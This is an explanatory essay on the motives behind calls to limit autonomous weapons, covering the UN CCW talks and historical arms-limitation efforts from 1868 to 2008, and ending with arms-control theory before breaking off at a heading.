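# Why states and companies call for limits on autonomous weapons: humanitarian concern and fear of losing a technological race

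## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the kinds of motive

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Supporters of limits include governments, peace groups, the Red Cross, and some of the companies and researchers who build artificial intelligence, but their reasons differ. Many object to a machine killing a person. Others object to war itself, and some expect a rival to gain more than they would from an unrestricted arms race.

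The reasons for supporting limits matter because they can lead to different treaties. A government that wants to protect people from machines has little reason to accept a treaty that leaves out weapons aimed at people, while a government that mainly wants to slow a rival might accept one. Nobody can observe a motive, so claims about why a state or company supports limits are inferences from what it proposes, what it builds, and what its officials say in public and in private. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

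### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980, defends ships against missiles and aircraft. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it. Weapons of this kind caused little public alarm for decades, probably because they fired mostly at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. The current debate is about machine learning, which could let a weapon operate in much more cluttered surroundings and pick out individual people.

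Landmines are a borderline case. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists them among weapons with autonomous functions, because once someone has armed a mine, its trigger detonates it without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) also notes that some classifications include landmines, and that a weapon needs no AI to qualify. The argument against including them is that mines do not select targets. Selecting, as Sari points out, means preferring one candidate over others by some criterion, and a mine explodes under whatever steps on it.

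On 4 September 2026, the UN expert group in Geneva agreed on a description of a "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the wording. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the operator and with loss of life as the result. A provisional version from November 2024, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2025), used "identify and/or select". Requiring both functions makes it harder to classify a mine as a LAWS, though the wording does not settle the matter. Phalanx still seems to qualify, since it can shoot at an aircraft with a crew.

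AI that only recommends targets to a person falls outside the definition. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora system reportedly compares phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. Neither system applies force. Sari's criterion is that at least one human decision comes between such a system's output and an attack. The US military also has an intermediate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen.

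In practice the line between autonomous weapons and decision-support software is less firm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the error can lead directly to an attack, whereas the same error in decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person may end up passively approving whatever the software recommends. The new UN wording adds another difficulty by replacing "functionally integrated" components, the phrase in earlier drafts, with components "operating together". The group's chair said that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! post, because in a network of sensors, software and weapons the looser phrase could cover equipment that only *might* feed data to an autonomous weapon.

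### How the Geneva talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that has been in force since 1983. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes it as a framework treaty. It starts from two general rules of international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war), which prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Five separate protocols so far apply these rules to particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be another protocol.

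Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a group of governmental experts (GGE) has held the talks since 2017. All CCW parties can take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can attend. The group's last mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the content of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty. The group met formally for thirty days, working from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. It can only make recommendations to the CCW parties, which take the decisions. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties renewed the talks without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

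Both the group and the parties work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. A state may let through a text it dislikes, but any state can block one, so a few determined delegations can weaken it. An automatic United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records reactions to the September 2026 report a week later. Austria's delegate called the outcome well below Austria's expectations and complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate welcomed the report and repeated that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In another United Nations transcript from the same month, Türkiye's delegate said that the text set no new legal standards and should not serve as a step towards a treaty. All three countries had joined the consensus, so joining it is very weak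 evidence of what a state wants, and even weaker evidence of its motives.

Officials disagree about whether the consensus rule is a good one. Some told Blanchard and Goussac that consensus gives a text more legitimacy than a vote in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can create a false impression of global agreement. Others said that requiring consensus leads to deadlock.

States also disagree about what the talks should produce. A binding instrument, such as a CCW protocol, creates legal duties for the states that join it. A political declaration, such as the one on military AI and autonomy that the United States launched in 2023, can influence behaviour but creates no legal duties. A binding instrument is not necessarily strict, because it can simply restate existing law. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group has since replaced, prohibited autonomous weapons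 that are already illegal because they are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also included more practical measures, such as limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, but introduced them with "should".

A growing number of states favour a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. Supporters disagree about what to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law worldwide, wants the ban to include unpredictable weapons and all weapons that target people directly, as it explained in its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. Other supporters would ban only what existing law forbids.

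"Meaningful human control" is a disputed standard for how much human judgment the use of force must involve. States that want a total ban, such as Serbia and Kiribati, treat human control as an ethical requirement. The United States and Russia reject the phrase, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), a survey of national positions. The US argues that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, while Russia accepts that humans should have control but wants each state to decide how. The 2025 draft instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves much to whoever judges the context.

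### Six motives for supporting limits

The motives that come up most often are these:

- A humanitarian motive: the actor wants to prevent harm or indignity to the people a weapon would strike.
- A pacifist motive: the actor opposes war, or armament in general.
- Fear of being overtaken: the actor expects a rival to gain more from an unrestricted race.
- Fear of the race itself: the actor thinks that competition would leave all sides less secure, whoever leads.
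- The wish to preserve a lead: the actor is ahead and wants rules that stop others from catching up.
- Commercial or reputational interest: a company expects limits to help its business or its standing with customers, staff or the public.

A state that fears being overtaken would lose interest in limits if it became confident of winning, but a state that fears the race itself would still want them, because it expects to be worse off even if it wins. Worry about rivals often reduces support for limits. Some of the people Blanchard and Goussac interviewed said that worsening security made restraint harder to support, and that some states did not want to constrain themselves more than their adversaries. This worry gives a state reason to support limits only if it expects them to restrain its rivals too.

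Most actors seem to have more than one motive. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom is a pacifist organisation, and its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, titled one of its 2025 reports on the Geneva talks "Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice". But Varella (2026), writing for the same programme in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, argued for rules to protect civilians and keep humans in control, which someone who does not object to war as such could also support. Kiribati's call for a ban draws on ethics and on the country's memory of living through 33 nuclear tests between 1957 and 1962.

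The ICRC's June paper is a harder case. Most of it concerns harm to civilians and the ethics of delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. The ICRC also warns of an arms race and tells developers that clear rules would spare them costly redesigns and legal risk. This does not suggest that the ICRC has a commercial motive. Advocates choose arguments to persuade their audience, so the reasons they give may reflect the audience's concerns more than their own.

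The motives of states are further complicated because each state consists of many people. Interviewees told Blanchard and Goussac that when a foreign ministry leads on a state's position, it tends to put humanitarian concerns first, while a defence ministry tends to stress military usefulness. Parliaments can also press for limits, as the Dutch parliament did in 2019 when it called for binding international rules. A government's apparently mixed motives may therefore be a compromise between offices that each have a fairly simple motive.

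### Five tests for inferring a motive

Stated reasons alone are a poor guide to motive, so it helps to check them against other evidence. None of the five tests below is decisive, and each is better at ruling out some motives than at identifying the right one.

What a proposed limit covers can be evidence of the motive behind it. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature. A humanitarian would write this sort of limit, since it concentrates on danger to people and still allows a system that shoots down missiles. An actor that feared being overtaken would more likely ask for limits on whatever its rival does best, whether or not that endangers civilians. But the forum also shapes the proposals. The CCW deals with humanitarian law, and most states regard the security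 side of autonomous weapons as outside the expert group's remit, so even a state with purely strategic reasons would have to write a humanitarian-looking proposal in Geneva. Coverage is therefore most informative about motive when it differs from what the stated reason would require.

One test of motive is whether the limit would bind the state proposing it. A state that offers to give up something valuable is probably not just making a gesture or protecting its lead. But a state that fears the race might make the same offer as one with humanitarian reasons, so the test cannot distinguish them. It also works badly for states with no prospect of building the weapons, which give up nothing by banning them, and for limits on weapons that nobody has. One of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees said that a ban on "non-existent" autonomous weapons would be unacceptable.

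It is often easier to establish what a state or company that proposes limits is building, from budgets, tests and exports, than what it intends. A large weapons programme is strong evidence against a pacifist motive but much weaker evidence of insincerity. A government that sincerely wants a mutual limit may keep building until it gets one, for fear of being the only one to stop. From the outside, it looks the same as a government that is using the talks to buy time. A state that builds nothing may have principles or may lack money.

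Private records and interviews come closest to the reasons that officials give one another. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed representatives from every UN regional group and found that states weigh considerations that rarely come up in the public debate. Confidentiality made this possible, but it also usually prevents readers from matching a reason to a country. Officials may not know why their government took a position, or may prefer a flattering account of it. Internal documents would be better evidence, but most are still closed because the debate is so recent.

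One test of motive is whether a state's or company's position changes as its capability changes. If a state supports a ban while it is behind and drops it after catching up, fear of being overtaken is the obvious explanation. That explanation is much less likely if the state keeps supporting the ban once it has the weapon. But other things change at the same time, especially governments and threats, and these can also affect a state's position. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all cited security concerns, not a new ability to make mines, when they announced their withdrawal from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They may have cared about mine victims all along but feared invasion more.

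## Mixed motives in earlier weapons bans, 1868 to 2008

Historians can already read many of the private letters and cabinet papers behind older weapons bans. These show that governments had humanitarian, strategic and financial reasons from the start.

In 1868 the Russian government invited other states to St Petersburg to ban an exploding bullet that its own army had developed. The army first wanted the bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons, but a later version also exploded on hitting something as soft as a human body. The war minister, Dmitry Milyutin, thought it improper to fire this at soldiers, and the government of Tsar Alexander II sought a general ban. The St Petersburg Declaration prohibited explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grammes, which ruled out exploding rifle bullets but not artillery shells. It also set out the principle, which later bans borrowed, that a weapon goes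 too far if it uselessly aggravates the suffering of men it has already disabled, or makes their death inevitable. This summary of the principle is by Captain William Crozier, a member of the US delegation to the Hague peace conference, and appears in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an account that another US delegate published in 1900.

Russia gave up an exploding bullet it already had, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But it lost very little, because ordinary bullets already put soldiers out of action and rivals could have copied the new one. The declaration also bound its parties only in wars against each other, so Britain could sign it without restricting what its troops fired in colonial wars.

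### The Tsar's appeal of August 1898

Thirty years later Alexander's grandson, Nicholas II, sought much broader limits on weapons. On 24 August 1898 his foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, handed foreign diplomats in St Petersburg an appeal for a conference on lasting peace and on limits to the growth of armaments. *The Czar and Disarmament*, a note by an economist of the time, reprints the text. The appeal cites the Emperor's "magnanimous and humanitarian views", but much of its argument is economic: armaments were diverting labour and capital from productive work, and states were spending millions on weapons that a single discovery could make worthless the next day.

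The best-known account of the appeal's origin appears in *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), an article in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age, which took it from the St Petersburg correspondent of London's Daily Telegraph. By Easter 1898 Germany and France had equipped their armies with improved, faster-firing artillery, and Russia and Austria-Hungary would have to spend heavily to match them. Russia's war minister, General Aleksei Kuropatkin, pointed out that if both countries bought the guns, their relative strength would not change, and he suggested they agree not to buy them. Muraviev took the written proposal to the finance minister, Sergei Witte, who objected that Austria was sure to refuse and that the offer would make Russia look short of money. Witte suggested asking all the powers to economise instead. A council of ministers then rejected Kuropatkin's plan and considered a draft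 of the appeal.

On this account, the appeal was a request for a pause, presented as a peace initiative. But Kuropatkin argued that neither side would gain from the race, not that Austria would win it. His argument is closer to fear of the race itself than to fear of being overtaken. Witte's version had the advantage that inviting everyone avoided drawing attention to Russia's particular difficulty.

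The story may be unreliable, because it appeared nine years after the event, came from a journalist friendly with Witte, and makes Witte look rather better than his colleagues. But there is other evidence of a financial motive. Best (1999), in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, notes that foreign statesmen suspected one at once. Russia was trying to modernise its industry and found the cost of armaments harder to bear than Germany or Austria-Hungary did, and Austria was equipping its army with new artillery. Even if the conversations between ministers did not go quite as Witte's friend reported them, money almost certainly played a part.

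There is also some evidence that Nicholas was sincere. Ivan Bloch, a Russian railway magnate, had written a six-volume study arguing that modern weapons would make a great war unwinnable and bankrupt the countries that fought it. Hucker (2015) writes in *British Peace Activism and ‘New’ Diplomacy* that this argument resonated with the Tsar. Best cites a librarian at the International Court in The Hague who had been in touch with Russian archivists and was confident that Nicholas had seen the book, probably through Witte. The British journalist W. T. Stead said that the Tsar had told him in person of Bloch's influence, but Stead was campaigning for the conference and had reason to believe in it. Bloch's influence would not rule out the financial motive, because much of his case against war was economic.

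Russia's conduct in Asia counts heavily against a pacifist motive. Months before the appeal, it sent warships to Port Arthur, in northern China, and forced China to lease it the port. According to *Hague Conferences*, an encyclopedia article, the Russian government also wanted international recognition of its recent gains in China. The Russian scholars Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), however, credit Russian diplomacy with seeking a just and stable international order in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*. Best guesses that the Tsar's motives were mixed, as most people's are. That seems right, since a ruler could dread a European war and still want a port in China.

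### What Russia asked for

Russia's proposals are better evidence of its motives than anything people said about the Tsar's character. A programme Muraviev circulated in January 1899 proposed freezing the size and budgets of armies and navies, and banning submarines, new firearms, more powerful gunpowder and explosives dropped from balloons. It also proposed arbitration between states and a revision of the laws of war. Twenty-six states sent delegates to The Hague, where the conference opened in May. At the conference, Russia proposed freezing peacetime troop numbers and army budgets for five years and naval budgets for three.

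Colonel Gilinsky, who presented the proposals, said openly that their purpose was both humanitarian and economic. He denied any selfish interest, noting that Russia called up less than 30 per cent of its young men while other states called up at least twice that share, so Russia would be stopping when it still had the most room to enlarge its army.

This argument was weaker than it sounds. According to official Russian figures reprinted in *The Czar and Disarmament*, Russia kept more than a million men under arms in peacetime, against 589,000 for France and 585,000 for Germany. But it spent only about 770 francs a year on each soldier, compared with about 1,160 in Germany and 1,630 in France. A freeze on numbers would have kept Russia's army the largest in Europe, and a ban on new weapons would have saved that poorly funded army from re-equipping. Gilinsky also asked to exempt troops in Central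 Asia and the Amur region, on the border with China, as colonial forces, and Russia might well have wanted more soldiers in those areas.

The proposals on particular weapons follow the same pattern. The main armies already had much the same rifle, so Russia proposed that nobody should adopt a new type. Their field guns differed considerably, so Russia proposed a ceiling at the level of the best gun in use anywhere, which left armies with worse guns free to catch up. No humanitarian principle would treat rifles and field guns differently, and the Russian delegate described the aim of the rifle freeze as purely economic. A state that was level in rifles and behind in guns would have wanted these rules. However, the ceiling would not have stopped Austria from buying better guns, so by 1899 Russia was apparently no longer pursuing the saving that Kuropatkin had reportedly wanted.

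### How other governments read the offer

Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany dismissed the appeal as an attempt to relieve the drain on Russia's resources. Hucker quotes his remark that he would go along with the "conference comedy" but keep his dagger at his side during the waltz. In London, the War Office worried that the appeal might be a ruse to weaken the British navy until a coalition could challenge it. In its instructions to the British delegates, the War Office also argued that better weapons had made war shorter and more humane, partly on the grounds that there had been 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and only 21 in the nineteenth.

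British ministers were blunter in their private letters. Anderson's *“Jacky” Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference* quotes a January 1899 letter to the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, from George Goschen, the minister in charge of the navy. Goschen wrote that the Russian programme showed "the absurdity of the whole business". He expected each power to try to make another look responsible for the "inevitable collapse", and concluded that Britain would have to behave as if the proceedings were serious. Salisbury had already asked for a letter of acceptance in suitably sympathetic and rather vague terms. These letters are strong evidence about British motives because Goschen was not writing for the public.

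Governments came anyway, largely because none wanted to be the one that refused. The appeal had delighted the peace movement. More than a million people signed a women's petition supporting it, and Stead toured Europe, started a weekly paper called War Against War! and organised a national convention in London. The delegates were therefore under public pressure to support something most of their governments did not believe in.

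The delegates dismissed the freeze quite quickly. Germany's delegate, General Gross von Schwarzhoff, said that his country was growing richer, not collapsing under its taxes, and that a German law already committed it to enlarging its army until 1902 or 1903. He also argued that troop numbers meant little on their own, because an army's strength also depended on its railways, fortresses, training and reserves. Sweden and Norway warmly supported the idea of limits but pointed out that a freeze would lock them into a military system dating back two centuries. Every member of the military sub-committee except Gilinsky concluded that the plan was unworkable. The conference then agreed unanimously that limiting military spending was "greatly to be desired" and left the matter to further study.

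Suspicion of Russia made agreement harder, but von Schwarzhoff's technical objections would have applied to the same freeze whoever had proposed it. There was also no way to check compliance. Best reports that when inspection came up, a Dutch delegate said it would insult the honour of states to suppose them capable of breaking faith, and the senior German delegate agreed.

The proposals to freeze weapons also failed. No state voted for the ceiling on field guns, and even Russia abstained. A ban on automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted, received nine votes in favour, six against and six abstentions. Russia was the only great power to vote for it. Crozier explained that the United States did not think limits on military inventions made peace more likely.

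### What the conference adopted, and Mahan's objection to the gas ban

The conference did adopt three limits on weapons. One prohibited dropping explosives from balloons. Delegates first voted to make it permanent, but Crozier persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that existing balloons were too inaccurate to be useful and would mostly harm bystanders, but that future ones might be different. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the technology had improved enough to make bombing from the air a real prospect, and several major powers declined to renew the ban.

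A second declaration prohibited projectiles that spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The United States cast the only vote against, and Britain made its own support conditional on unanimity. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval strategist who served as a US delegate, gave three reasons for refusing:

- No country had a working gas shell, so nobody could know whether it would be decisive or would cause needless injury.
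- People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and now everyone used them.
- It was illogical to be tender about gassing men while accepting that a torpedo could throw four or five hundred sailors into the sea at midnight to drown.

Mahan had a point about consistency. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, advocates of gas later supported this kind of argument with casualty figures. Britain listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed in the First World War, of whom no more than 6,062, or about 3 per cent, died. That rate is low compared with bullets and shrapnel, though it leaves out what the survivors suffered. Mahan's first argument is harder to accept as a general rule, because once a weapon has proved effective, armies will have a reason to keep it. His position also fitted the general American reluctance to restrict inventions,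 so it is difficult to tell how far it came from concern for logic rather than a wish to leave new weapons unrestricted.

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. It applied only in wars between its parties, and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting. States complied while gas had little military use. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, which the wording arguably did not cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

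The third limit, on bullets that expand or flatten in the body, caused the bitterest argument because one state, Britain, was using them. Its troops in India had the dum-dum bullet, which left part of its lead core exposed. Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, said that ordinary small-calibre bullets did not reliably stop a charging enemy. In one campaign on the Indian frontier, a man hit five times had walked a considerable distance to a British hospital. Crozier objected that the draft banned one method of construction and left designers free to invent crueller ones, so he proposed banning all bullets that wounded more severely than necessary. The committee approved the original text by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States against.

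Most of the states in the majority gave up nothing. The United States and Germany both said they did not intend to use expanding bullets, and Best suggests that continental newspaper readers greatly enjoyed seeing Britain accused. The Dutch delegate who reported on the issue privately tried to win the British over by pointing out that the ban would not cover what he called savage warfare, meaning the colonial wars for which Britain had developed the bullet. Britain refused to sign in 1899 but joined in 1907.

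### Britain's campaign against submarines, 1921 to 1922

The Russian programme of 1899 had included a proposed ban on submarines, which was not adopted. Britain championed the idea when the five main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 to limit their fleets. The powers agreed on a ratio for capital ships, the largest warships, but found it much harder to agree on submarines. During the First World War, German submarines had sunk merchant ships on an enormous scale, often without warning, and had threatened Britain with starvation.

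The United States first proposed tonnage limits higher than most of the navies' existing tonnage. After Britain called for abolition, the Americans proposed lower limits. The Admiralty gave the figures below, in tons, to the UK Parliament.

| Country | Built or under construction | First US proposal | Second US proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94,600 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Great Britain | 80,476 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
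| Japan | 32,219 | 54,000 | 31,452 |
| France | 30,873 | 31,500 | 31,391 |
| Italy | 20,257 | 31,500 | 21,000 |

Lord Lee, who had Goschen's old job as head of the navy, made the British case. *Case for Abolition* (Evening Post, 1921), a newspaper's summary of the official record, reports that he called the submarine a weapon of murder and piracy that had drowned more than 20,000 civilians. He also argued that it was useless for honest defence. Germany had built 375 submarines and lost 203, he said, yet they had not hit a single ship of Britain's main fleet, and about fifteen million troops had crossed the Channel in spite of them. Their only real success had been sinking twelve million tons of merchant shipping. Lee thought that merely limiting submarines would not be enough, because a country that kept a few of them and some trained crews could expand quickly in a war.

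Lee was open about Britain's interest. He called the submarine the greatest menace to Britain's food supplies, and complained that Britain had needed some three thousand vessels to hunt German submarines, though Germany had rarely had more than nine or ten at sea at a time. To show that Britain was serious, he offered to scrap its entire submarine fleet, about 80,000 tons, if the other powers did the same. The offer was genuine, but it also favored Britain, which had a vast merchant fleet and would still have had one of the two strongest surface navies in the world.

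Britain's response to an earlier proposal makes its strategic motive clearer. Anderson notes that in 1893 the Netherlands had suggested protecting private property at sea from capture in wartime, and that Britain had curtly refused to discuss it. So Britain wanted merchant ships to be safe from submarines but not from its own cruisers. A humanitarian could defend this distinction, since a cruiser can seize a ship without drowning anyone, but it also suited Britain because it had the stronger surface navy.

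Albert Sarraut, for France, condemned the way Germany had used submarines but not the weapon itself, which he called mainly defensive. France needed long-range submarines to protect its distant colonies and the routes to them, and he argued that large ones were more humane because they had room to rescue the crews of ships they sank. France also had its own interest in keeping submarines, since it had just accepted a limit on capital ships of about a third of Britain's, and submarines were the affordable way to make up for this. Later in the conference it insisted on a right to 90,000 tons of them, nearly three times what it had. Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, replied that such a fleet would mainly threaten Britain, which would then accept no limit on vessels for hunting submarines.

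Italy, Japan and the American delegation's own advisory committee joined France in opposing the abolition of submarines, according to a 1927 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, though France usually gets the blame for the failure. The committee wanted to outlaw unlimited submarine warfare but called the submarine "particularly an instrument of weak naval powers". It thought that the United States, which was short of cruisers, needed a large submarine force to hold its outlying possessions. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, who chaired the conference, added that submarines were cheap enough for countries not at the conference to build. Capital ships were too expensive for those countries, which was one reason the five powers could settle the question of capital ships among themselves.

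The powers agreed on no limit to submarine tonnage, but they did sign a treaty, first drafted by the American delegate Elihu Root, that required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships when they stopped merchant vessels. Balfour persuaded the other delegations to strengthen it with an amendment under which the five powers would immediately treat a ban on using submarines against merchant shipping as binding among themselves, without waiting for other countries to agree. The treaty never took effect because all five powers had to ratify it and France did not. The milder rule about stopping merchant ships became law in the 1930s, and even Germany accepted it. In the Second World War, Germany abandoned the rule within months, and the United States abandoned it against Japan on the first day of the war between them.

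### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The three best-known bans of recent decades began among people with much less to gain. The first was on blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in the 1980s, and the ICRC convened experts to study it. By 1995 such lasers were close to battlefield use. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one at arms fairs. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes that year, and a few months later, in September, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October the CCW parties adopted a protocol against them by consensus.

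The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol on blinding lasers, though the United States took until 2009. They gave up very little. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it allows the rangefinders, target designators and lasers aimed at enemy optics that armies depend on, even if these sometimes blind someone. A state with expensive, well-trained pilots also had a selfish reason to want cheap blinding weapons banned. This probably made the American change of mind easier, though the timing suggests that publicity mattered too. There is no well-documented case since then of an army using a banned laser in war.

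By contrast, armies everywhere already had landmines. The CCW parties could agree only on modest restrictions in 1996, so Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. Campaign groups and the ICRC worked closely with these governments. At the final negotiations in Oslo, states could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and stayed out when the others refused. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas also stayed out. A total of 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

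Campaigners argued that giving up anti-personnel mines would do little military harm. The ICRC published a study of past conflicts which found that mines had rarely been decisive, and retired American generals, including the Gulf War commander Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly supported a ban. States that signed could also keep anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand. The campaigners were probably right about Canada or Belgium, but their argument was weaker for a country with a long border and a dangerous neighbour, such as Finland, which did not join the treaty until 2012 and has since decided to leave it.

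Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode at first and kill civilians years later. Israel's heavy use of them in southern Lebanon in 2006 had shown how much harm this could do, and later that year the CCW parties failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then started separate talks with a group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. More than a hundred states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel again stayed out.

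Some states gave up weapons that their armed forces wanted. Britain's ministry of defence had hoped to keep two types of cluster munition, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled it during the Dublin conference. However, the treaty's definition leaves out weapons that contain fewer than ten small bombs, provided that each bomb weighs more than four kilogrammes, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or disable itself if it fails. Germany, France and Sweden had or made anti-tank shells of this kind. The exception had a humanitarian argument behind it, because such weapons leave far fewer unexploded bombs, but it also let several European governments join the treaty without giving up their shells. Another article allows parties to fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which mattered to members of NATO.

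### How much the motive mattered

A limit proposed out of self-interest could still be adopted. Russia's 1899 programme contained both the freeze on armies and the ban on bombing from balloons, and the conference rejected the freeze but adopted the balloon ban. Russia presumably had similar reasons for proposing both, so its motives cannot explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the freeze would have deprived the great powers of something they valued, while the balloon ban would not. In 1999, Best concluded that the weapons states had banned universally were those that the major powers "could persuade themselves they could do without". The 2008 ban on cluster munitions also fits this conclusion, since the major powers that were unwilling to give them up did not join.

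Doubts about motives probably made refusal easier. The Kaiser could dismiss the Tsar's appeal as a comedy because he thought he knew the motive behind it, and delegates in Washington could see why Britain, an island nation, wanted to abolish submarines. But it is hard to find a case in which a state gave up a weapon it valued because it trusted the proposer, or kept one it did not need out of suspicion. France and the United States objected to abolishing submarines because of what submarines could do for a weaker fleet, and that objection would have applied even if Britain's motives had been altruistic.

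The landmine and cluster munition campaigns went ahead without the states that objected. They could do so partly because their aim was humanitarian. A landmine treaty can still protect many people even if Russia and the United States don't join. Kuropatkin's deal, by contrast, was useless without Austria, and Britain would have gained nothing from a submarine ban that France had not joined.

Whether states kept to a limit has depended more on how useful the weapon became and what threats they faced than on who proposed the limit or why. The gas declaration failed once both sides thought gas might break a deadlock. The balloon ban lapsed when aircraft became useful, and states on Russia's border began leaving the landmine treaty when they feared invasion. Humanitarian reasons seem to have had one lasting effect, on states that never joined. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, the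 United States used almost no anti-personnel mines, although no treaty banned it from doing so. The stigma that campaigners had attached to mines probably contributed, though the United States had other reasons to avoid them, including the danger to its own fast-moving troops.

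## When fear of losing a race leads a state to accept limits

A government that expects a rival to build better weapons can build faster or propose limits on both sides. Russia's war minister reportedly wanted a limit on new guns in 1898, and Britain proposed abolishing submarines in 1921, but many other governments have responded to the same fear by arming. Since about 1960, scholars have tried to explain why a government chooses limits or arms. Most wrote about nuclear weapons, though much of their reasoning applies to any two rivals.

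### From a common interest to the arms control paradox

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies had good reasons to cooperate over weapons in particular, because a war could leave both of them worse off than a settlement. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this argument was unusual. Most people who thought about disarmament saw it as separate from defence, or even opposed to it, and assumed that enemies' interests conflicted most over weapons. A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2022) quotes Schelling and Halperin's three aims, which were to make war less likely, to make it less violent if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Having fewer weapons was not an aim in itself, and Schelling wrote in *The Future of Arms Control*, an article also from 1961,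 that arms control might not even reduce armament by some measures.

They worried most about weapons that give a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose two countries both want peace, but each could destroy most of the other's missiles in a surprise attack. If one comes to think war is likely, it has a reason to attack first. The other can see this and prepares to strike too, which makes the first more nervous. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". An agreement that made both sides' missiles harder to destroy would help both countries, whichever was ahead. Jervis points out that only some wars start this way. Others start because a country wants something and thinks nobody will stop it, and making that country's missiles safer could be a mistake.

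Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who wrote reports for the US government, had much less faith in arms control. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that countries need it when they are hostile to each other, but their hostility prevents them from agreeing, and by the time they are friendly enough to agree, it hardly matters. Arms control is therefore "either impossible or unimportant", which Gray called the arms control paradox. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, an admiring summary of Gray's work, supports his argument with a remark about the Soviet Union by Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". In August 2026 a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which Payne co-founded, mocked the idea that hostile states would limit weapons they consider critical to their goals.

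Gray's paradox is difficult to test. In May 1972 President Nixon signed the first limits on long-range missiles in Moscow, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using. A defender of Gray could reply that US-Soviet relations had already begun to improve. But if every agreement counts as proof that its parties were not hostile enough to prevent it, the paradox is true by definition. The end of the Cold War fits Gray's view better. Jervis thought the unprecedented progress of those years owed more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to new technology or clever proposals.

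### Glaser's reply

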